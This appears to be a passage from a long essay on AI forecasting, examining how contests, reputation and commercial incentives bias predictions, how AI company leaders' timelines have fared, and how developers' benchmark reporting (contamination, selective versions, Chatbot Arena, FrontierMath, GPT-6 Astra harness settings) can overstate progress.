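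Missing many ranges is weaker evidence of overconfidence when the questions are related. If ten questions are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster has a one-in-600 chance of missing at least five of the 90% ranges. If all ten depend on the same thing, the forecaster misses either none or all of them, with a one-in-ten chance of missing all. Real questions fall between these extremes. In the 2025 survey, for instance, about half the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research, yet the forecasts were too low for some and too high for others.

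The same caution applies to the forecasters who expected the most from 2026. Someone who always predicts very fast progress will look brilliant after one fast year, however narrow their ranges. Their answers to a few questions in each of five years would be better evidence of how well they forecast than their answers to fifty questions in one year, especially if some of the questions were about things that better language models do not directly affect.

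### Forecasting to win

Forecasters can be too sure of what they believe, and competition between them can also reward them for stating something they don't believe.

In a hypothetical contest, 12 forecasters all believe that a milestone has a 25% chance of arriving in 2028, a 50% chance in 2029 and a 25% chance in 2030. Each names one year, and those who name the right one share a prize of $1,200. Their honest best guess is 2029. If all 12 name it, each has a 50% chance of winning $100, so each has expected winnings of $50. If one forecaster switches to 2030, their chance of winning falls to 25%, but they would keep the whole prize, so their expected winnings rise to $300. The switch also triples their expected squared error, from 0.5 to 1.5.

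Others will follow until three people name 2028, six name 2029 and three name 2030. Everyone's forecast is then worth $100, so nobody gains by switching. To an outsider, the 12 experts would seem to disagree, although they all believe the same thing.

This is a small version of the model that Laster and colleagues built, in which employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of being right when others are wrong. Forecasters all name the average outcome when only accuracy counts, but their forecasts spread out in proportion to the true probabilities when only publicity counts. The average forecast stays unbiased if those probabilities are symmetric, because guessing low becomes more profitable when many forecasters guess high.

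Their data fit the model. Growth forecasts from manufacturers and other industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Those from independent forecasters, who need publicity to attract clients, differed by 0.82 points. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. Independent forecasters might also use different methods or be more overconfident. The press made bold forecasts safer by celebrating the winner each year and rarely mentioning whoever did worst.

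A forecaster who cares about reputation may instead stay close to everyone else. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare the two incentives in a model where each forecaster combines a shared expectation with private evidence. Suppose everyone expects a milestone in 2035, one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2029, and the two sources are equally reliable. That forecaster's honest forecast is 2032, halfway between the two dates.

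| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 0.50 | 2032 |
| To seem well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | Mid-2033 |
| To win a contest with very many entrants | 0.62 | Early 2031 |

A forecaster concerned with reputation would say mid-2033, even though their own best guess is 2032. If they honestly said 2032, the audience could work out that their private evidence pointed to 2029. Because the forecaster's best guess is 2032, they expect that evidence will probably look poor in hindsight. They would rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 2032, and an honest person with that evidence would say mid-2033. In the contest, by contrast, forecasters benefit from moving away from 2035 because they would share the prize with fewer rivals.

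If many forecasters have independent evidence that is right on average, and the milestone arrives in 2029, the average of their forecasts is closest in the contest and furthest off when they protect their reputations. The reputational forecasts are also only half as spread out as honest ones, so the group would look more certain but be less accurate. The reputational result assumes that the audience takes forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the audience understands the incentive, forecasters can't convey everything they know, and may say only whether they expect more or less than everyone else.

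Lichtendahl and Winkler's study of competition between people who state probabilities bears more directly on overconfidence. Suppose Ana and a rival both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the lower Brier score wins. If both say 70%, they tie. If Ana says 80% and her rival still says 70%, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and her expected score rises only from 0.21 to 0.22. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises the study as showing that forecasters who want to beat others state more extreme probabilities, as if they were overconfident. The site suggests that readers move such probabilities back toward 50%. For rare events, it would be safer to move them toward the base rate, since a forecast of 2% may be sensible.

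The studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review find that share analysts exaggerate their private information when they forecast company earnings, as the contest model predicts. But strategy may not be the whole explanation. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that individuals revise their economic forecasts too strongly, even people who are not professional forecasters and have much less to gain from publicity.

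These incentives exist in AI forecasting, but their effect on it is still conjecture. The Metaculus tournament gave its prizes to the top finishers, and a writer who names a startling date for AGI may get more attention than one who gives a 30-year range. Showing that the incentives change AI forecasts would take something like comparing what the same people say in public and in anonymous surveys. These incentives can't explain much of what Carlini found, because his readers had no prize to win and were anonymous unless they chose otherwise.

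## Predictions by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies make public forecasts while competing for investors, staff and political support, which gives them a financial reason to predict rapid progress. They also know what their unreleased systems can do, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously.

### Reasons to say "soon"

Investors value a payoff more the sooner they expect it. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the company that built it, and an investor discounts future money at 20% a year. That payoff is worth $162 billion today if the investor expects AGI in ten years, and $694 billion if the investor expects it in two. A company head who persuades the investor to expect AGI in two years instead of ten makes the company look about four times as valuable without improving its technology.

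Competition adds to the pressure on leaders to predict that AGI will arrive soon. If one company predicts AGI in two years and another predicts it in ten, investors, engineers choosing an employer, and officials deciding whose advice to take may conclude that the second company is behind. A leader who privately expects AGI in ten years might therefore publicly predict something closer to two. Failed predictions damage a leader's credibility, but the damage is smallest when the prediction is vague or its date is several years away.

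Some companies gain by sounding cautious. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 20 to 30% of code, days after the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, had said 90%. IBM sells software and services to large companies and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so a slow transition arguably suits it.

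Emphasizing safety can also be profitable, and a company can do so while predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic's emphasis on safety helped it win business customers. In June 2026 the company warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, and urged an industry-wide pause. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and was valued at almost $1 trillion. The warning may have been entirely sincere, but it also gave investors reason to think that a huge advance was close.

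Leaders may also shorten their timelines because they see the evidence first. In November 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that progress was continuing, and by January 2025 he was confident that his company knew how to build AGI. Over the same winter Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his timeline from about ten years to three to five. OpenAI released its o3 results in December, between the earlier and later statements. Progress did speed up with reasoning models like o3, so it was reasonable to revise forecasts then.

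People who expect fast progress are more likely to found or join an AI company. Suppose one researcher in ten expects AGI within five years, and these researchers are nine times as likely as the others to join a frontier developer. Half of the developer's researchers would then expect AGI within five years, even if nobody exaggerates or learns anything new after joining.

Anthropic is the clearest example. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he sums up the hypotheses his Open Philanthropy team investigated as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

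People selected for their belief in fast progress can still be right. In an early 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled that in 2019, when he first saw language models improve with scale, he gave his expectations about a 50% chance of being right. People who acted on that belief now run some of the largest AI companies, partly because they were right. But someone who always expects fast progress would have done equally well over those years, so these leaders' success is weaker evidence that they would foresee a slowdown.

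### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known short-range prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. He said the world was "three to six months" from AI "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do and how to design it. People often left out the "may" when they repeated the twelve-month prediction. A photo caption in Fore's article, for example, reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code in a year.

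"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. Fore took it to mean all code. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the narrower reading, which is more favourable to Amodei, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* From public statements and conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including useful scripts that someone runs once and throws away would probably bring the company's share closer to 90% than to 50%, but most people would not count those.

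Amodei's own accounts varied. In September 2025 he gave the share at Anthropic as "70, 80, 90%". The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true of many teams but not uniformly. A few months later he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" because meeting it is far from replacing 90% of programmers.

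By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That was 14 months after Amodei's prediction of 90%, and Anthropic would presumably have said so if it had reached that share. If the log-odds kept rising at the same rate as between October 2025, when the share was about 50%, and May, the share would reach 90% in about September 2026, a year after the latest date Amodei gave. The 50% is an outsider's estimate and the 80% is a minimum, so Anthropic could have reached 90% some months earlier or later. The prediction was probably true of Anthropic by late 2026.

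It is harder to say whether this is true of the whole world. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, had saved the prediction to laugh at a year later, but in *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code. He offered no measurement, but argued that people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of this extra software, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of the programmer's work.

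This also explains why programmers need not become ten times as productive when AI writes 90% of their code. Greenblatt guessed that the gain would be less than twofold. A reader objected that Anthropic's engineers review what they merge, so the gain should be at least fourfold unless quality had collapsed. But code that passes review can still be worth little, like a tool that saves someone five minutes a month.

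Greenblatt was more worried by Amodei's reluctance to admit that the date had passed than by how early it was. Anthropic wants the public to trust what it reports about AI's dangers, but it also has an incentive to make progress look fast and its past predictions look right. Greenblatt also feared that criticism like his would discourage company heads from making specific predictions, so he promised to praise those who made them.

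### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. An essay by Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It can also run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". When Greenblatt examined the forecast in autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he knew of no other AI company with an official date for anything like AGI.

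To make the forecast checkable, Greenblatt listed what such a system should be able to do: run AI research without human help at least as fast as people do, carry out nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, he will consider the forecast false.

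Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic never stated a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. On those figures, success would favour Anthropic over Greenblatt by about eight to one, but failure would favour Greenblatt by only about two to one. One missed date would therefore be modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

His main objection was that progress would have to far exceed every trend he looked at. METR's measurements suggested a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026 and an 80% horizon of about three hours. He thought AI would do worse on real engineering work than on METR's tasks, and that full automation might come several years after AI did well on easy benchmarks.

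He also considered why the trends might break. AI could speed up AI research, but the speed-up would have to be very large very early. Time horizons could start growing faster than exponentially, but that would have to happen almost immediately. A breakthrough could cause a jump, but he thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trends altogether, because AI agents had gone from almost useless at software engineering to fairly good in 18 months.

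Greenblatt then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate which milestones should come before it. The table compares these milestones with later evidence, including findings by METR and Cotra.

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast seemed to require | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks | Anthropic's research staff estimated 4 times the output; METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February and at least 16 with the next leading model |
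| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | By November staff informally reported a figure of about 12 times; METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | In August employees were still directing and checking AI agents |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Not yet due |

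Greenblatt meant this timeline to show that the forecast was implausible, but AI progress kept up with its first step. He had assumed that AI could handle real engineering tasks half as long as METR's, so a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to an eight-hour working day. AI reached both of his year-end horizons by about April, so the trend he relied on was too slow. He had also expected engineers to work only about twice as fast by early 2027.

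The remaining steps are much larger. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

AI has also improved at research. Anthropic asked its agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in 800 combined hours, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

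In another test, Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path, and it asked AI to suggest a better next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the 64% figure, because the researchers' choices at those moments were unusually poor and another copy of the AI judged the suggestions.

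Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that large gaps remained in AI's ability to choose which goals to pursue. METR's staff found a similar weakness in November, when none of the new evaluations that AI systems designed were useful. But AI already proves theorems that people could not, which is one of Amodei's examples of powerful AI. The forecast will probably not come true by early 2027, but its chances now look better than the 6% Greenblatt gave it.

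### Feeling faster

The largest speed-ups in the table are employees' own estimates, and people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

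METR began a second trial with newer tools in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now appeared to take 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI made the biggest difference, so METR decided to change its design.

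In METR's first trial, programmers thought their work took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but it took 1.19 times as long, an error of about 1.5-fold. Anthropic's figure of four times the output comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. An error of the same size would reduce that figure to about 2.7, which would still be a gain. Anthropic's staff may be better or worse judges than the programmers in the trial, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower than four.

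Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. METR's October estimate is more useful for judging the 2027 forecast because it is based on how fast the models themselves improved.

### Hits, misses and open dates

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher and writer, collects predictions every year and grades the ones that have come due. The statements in the table come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*.

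| Who and when | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, 2024 | AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025 | Taylor graded it mostly false |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything in 2025 or, failing that, 2026 "for sure" | Unmet, with less than a month left |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and more significant ones from 2028 | Correct for 2026, and too slow about the larger discoveries |
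| Altman, 2025 | AGI probably during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can invent theories as Einstein did, in about three to five years | Open until 2028 to 2030 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2025 | 50% chance of AGI within three years | Open until 2028 |

OpenAI's prediction shows that a frontier developer can also be too slow, since AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026.

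Legg's date is hard to attribute to the current competition with Altman and Musk, because he published an estimate in 2011, long before ChatGPT, that was centred on 2028. He has kept to it while other people's dates moved, though that doesn't make it right.

Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. She warns that she picked the predictions for convenience, and that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect striking progress. But she marked her own prediction wrong for underestimating language models. In 2023 she had doubted that by 2025 AI would solve a kind of word puzzle that is easy for people.

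Todd was less critical of company leaders, finding them only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Someone who heard a leader say "six months" and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Amodei's prediction about code falls at the slow end of that range, if Anthropic did reach 90% around September 2026.

Even when a forecast is off by no more than a year, the event can take three times as long as predicted. With the same proportional errors, the powerful AI that Anthropic forecast in March 2025 for about two years later would arrive between late 2026 and early 2031. Longer forecasts may not have the same proportional errors. The errors could be smaller if AI speeds up research, or larger if the last parts of the work prove hardest.

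A company's spending might show how firmly its leader believes in a date. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if AGI was so near. A company certain of its forecast would borrow heavily to build data centres. But that company could go bankrupt if the income arrived even a year late, so a leader who sincerely gives the date a 50% chance would probably limit spending too.

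### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees answering an internal poll have less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff about AI's future, and the polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

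These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. The surveys also differed slightly. According to Park's (2026) summary for the Korean forum PyTorchKR, the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, which removed 12 to 21% of people depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's 39% had risen to 44%, so the gap is large compared with changes from month to month.

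The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this difference. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each, so Anthropic's staff don't seem to have a different theory of the economy. But the gap could also arise if Anthropic mostly hires people who already expect rapid progress. Surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later would help separate the two explanations.

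The poll makes one version of the incentive argument less likely, that the heads of AI companies name early dates hardly anyone at their companies believes. Staff who own shares still benefit if outsiders expect fast progress, and they can't easily avoid being influenced by their colleagues' optimism, but their beliefs could be sincere.

### Does a motive make a forecast wrong?

Taylor made the general case against short timelines in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that money, status and secrecy push people to say that AGI is near, whether or not they are aware of it. As part of this argument, in a passage that Milan_Griffes (2019) quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, she described a fear that "Others", such as DeepMind or China, will develop AGI soon, so "We" must build it first to make it safe. This fear also gives people a reason to discuss strategy in private,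 where outsiders can't test the claims, which she thought had little evidence behind them.

One reader agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic but said this didn't make the opposite view true. Most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, not companies. Academics and charities have incentives too, since a technology with great promise and great danger creates demand for their advice.

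Other replies described pressure in the opposite direction. Earlier periods of excitement about AI had ended in funding collapses, and researchers who remembered them worried that hype would damage the field's credibility, so predicting a distant date sounded responsible to them. Someone could have used these motives to argue just as persuasively that long timelines were a scam.

Taylor also acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for short timelines had convinced her. Her case therefore rested partly on her judgement of the technology, and that judgement now looks mistaken. Six years later, a commenter who had distrusted the hype wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it.

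A leader's motive to exaggerate makes their statement weaker evidence, but not evidence for the opposite. Suppose an investor gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. A leader with inside knowledge would certainly say "soon" if AGI were that close, and would say it 80% of the time even if it weren't. Hearing "soon" should then raise the investor's estimate only to 35%. If the leader would say "soon" in every case, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall only if the leader names a later date, against their own interest.

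### When competition reduces bias

Competition can also make forecasters more honest. Stock analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too high, partly because their employers want business from the companies the analysts cover. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias* (2010), studied what happened when brokerage firms merged. If both firms had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one, so that company lost a forecaster for reasons that had little to do with its prospects.

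Hong and Kacperczyk compared these companies with others that the mergers had not affected. In the year after a merger, the remaining analysts' forecasts became more optimistic. The change was larger for companies that had few analysts before the merger, where losing one removes more of the competition. They argue that an independent analyst who gives an honest forecast makes it harder for the others to exaggerate, because investors can compare the forecasts and soon see who was right.

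AI companies compete under different conditions from those in the study. Businesses publish earnings every quarter, so analysts' forecasts can be checked soon, but a forecast of AGI may take years to resolve. The analysts were also forecasting other people's companies, whereas Amodei and Altman forecast the progress of their own. Another frontier developer would add another leader with the same reasons to name an early date. Krishna contradicted Amodei's 90% figure within days, but neither could check the other's figure. The study better supports adding independent forecasters with inside access, as METR had at Anthropic, than adding developers.

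## How rivalry distorts reported test scores

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence, but most forecasters must rely on published benchmark scores, many of which come from the developers themselves. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that high scores help a company win customers and hire engineers. A developer can follow a benchmark's rules and still report a score that overstates its model's capabilities or its own rate of progress.

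### How a score comes out too high

A model may already have seen the questions. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's problems and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it across widely used benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve a fraction *p* of the problems unaided, and a fraction *c* has leaked, all of which it gets right. Its score will be

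*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If a tenth of a test's problems leaked into the training data and the model answers all of those correctly, a model that would otherwise score 20% scores 28%, while one that would otherwise score 90% scores 91%. Contamination therefore inflates low scores most, and forecasters watch low scores for the first signs of a new ability.

Developers can also tune a model for a test without using its questions. Some respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey expected this on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in Python programs. Epoch AI agrees that developers were optimising for it. It mentions that Anthropic often listed the test first when announcing a model, and that some people's job was to raise scores on it. Some of the gain is real, because training a model to fix these faults does make it better at fixing them. But the score will overstate progress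 on kinds of programming that the developer didn't train the model for.

Developers can also make their models look better by choosing which results to publish. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for the company's previous model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that Anthropic reported more than doubling its previous model's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line. Both claims can be true and still mislead a forecaster who collects only headline figures. Suppose a new model gains an average of 5 points across ten benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the three largest gains, they will average about 16 points.

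Missing results can also make progress look too slow. At the end of 2025, the record on RE-Bench was 1.13, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had attempted only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. If so, the survey's forecast of 1.1, which looks nearly exact, was too low.

### Publishing the best of many versions

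Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. Chance moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, so a developer who publishes only the highest will report about 1,215.

| Versions tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
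|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra versions. Testing each version on four times as many questions would halve both the noise and the overstatement.

Versions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the random error, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the highest-scoring of ten versions is about 22 points above the average. Random error accounts for half of the variance, so about 11 of those points are overstatement and the other 11 reflect a better model.

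### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model can't win on reputation. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores, adjusting for which opponents each model faced. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 15 points should win about 52%.

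In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them.

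Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the launch. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers counted ten private versions from Google and none from academic laboratories. Between January and March they had collected about 5,800 contests, along with the anonymous models' answers about who made them. Those answers are sometimes wrong, so individual attributions could be mistaken, but Singh and colleagues think their counts are too low because they missed some versions.

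A company has good reasons to try several versions before a launch, but Singh and colleagues objected that the Arena let companies withdraw poor scores, and that only some companies seemed to know they could test many versions at once. They also noted that a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and a newer Google model on 21 November. They doubted that Google could have topped the table twice in eight days without testing several versions in parallel.

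The researchers could not see what Meta's private versions had scored, so in March 2025 they tested the Arena by submitting the same model twice without telling it. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the gap was ordinary luck, and a company could publish the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

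Their simulations of larger numbers of versions are less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, but the same assumptions cannot produce both results. With a standard deviation of 11 points, luck alone would add about 17 points for ten versions and 21 for 20. A much larger gain would require versions that really differ or scores noisier than those in the experiment.

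LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. It replied that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models since March 2024, that any company could submit more models, and that the public had no use for the scores of models nobody could try. It also objected that the simulation assumed a developer's best version scored highest only by luck, when voters might prefer it.

That last objection is right about real differences between versions, but the experiment with identical models shows that luck matters too. The Arena could separate real differences from luck by discarding the votes a developer used to choose a version and scoring that version only on new votes. If the old votes are kept and make up a quarter of the total, about a quarter of the gain from luck remains in the score.

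New votes would not remove the advantage of training on Arena data, because every contest gives the developer another example of what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 30%. They also trained copies of a model on equal amounts of data, varying how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. An AI judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain with human voters may be smaller.

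Singh and several of her colleagues worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. In November 2024, Cohere asked the organisers why one of its models appeared less often than its rivals' models. Cohere therefore had a stake in the outcome, but the test with identical models is simple enough for another company to repeat.

### FrontierMath and its funder

The FrontierMath dispute was about who had access to the questions. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, using unpublished problems that could not have been in models' training data. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work.

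Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that a contract had kept Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. No evidence has emerged that it broke the agreement.

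Access can help even a developer that keeps such a promise, because a developer that knows what the problems are like can choose similar training material or pick whichever version of a model does best on them. As a remedy, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for a set of about 50 problems. If a model did much worse on these than on the others, Epoch would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had used the solutions to the others. Epoch was still preparing the set when the dispute began, so the announced score had not passed this check.

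A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model solves 25% of problems on average, its score on 50 of them will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Its score on 240 other problems would have to be about 13 points higher for the gap to be clearly more than luck.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's December figure came from an earlier version tested under different conditions, so it could still have been accurate. But 10% was the more relevant number for forecasting what customers would be able to use.

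### Settings and the launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and several scores in the announcement changed after it went online. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and had risen to 83% by the next day, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. All four percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the ten-point fall was probably a difference of four problems. Astra's reported rate of false statements on one test fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%.

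OpenAI said it had made the corrections to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version and test conditions. Some of the changes did favour Anthropic. On a test of medical questions, for instance, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. But readers had little way to check. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't even give the number of questions in the test of false statements.

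The announcement also stated that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, reports results at six levels of effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% when it used features OpenAI had designed for it. The average was 98.3%, so picking the best level added only 1.6 points. A draft of OpenAI's announcement had given 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.99%, close to the result at the "high" setting, which happened to score best.

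The choice of harness had a much larger effect. A harness is the software that presents the problems to a model and manages its memory. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument against the standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI's products use both settings, so the standard harness understates how well the models perform for OpenAI's customers. ARC Prize prefers to give every developer's model the same simple harness so that it can compare the models themselves.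 It now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

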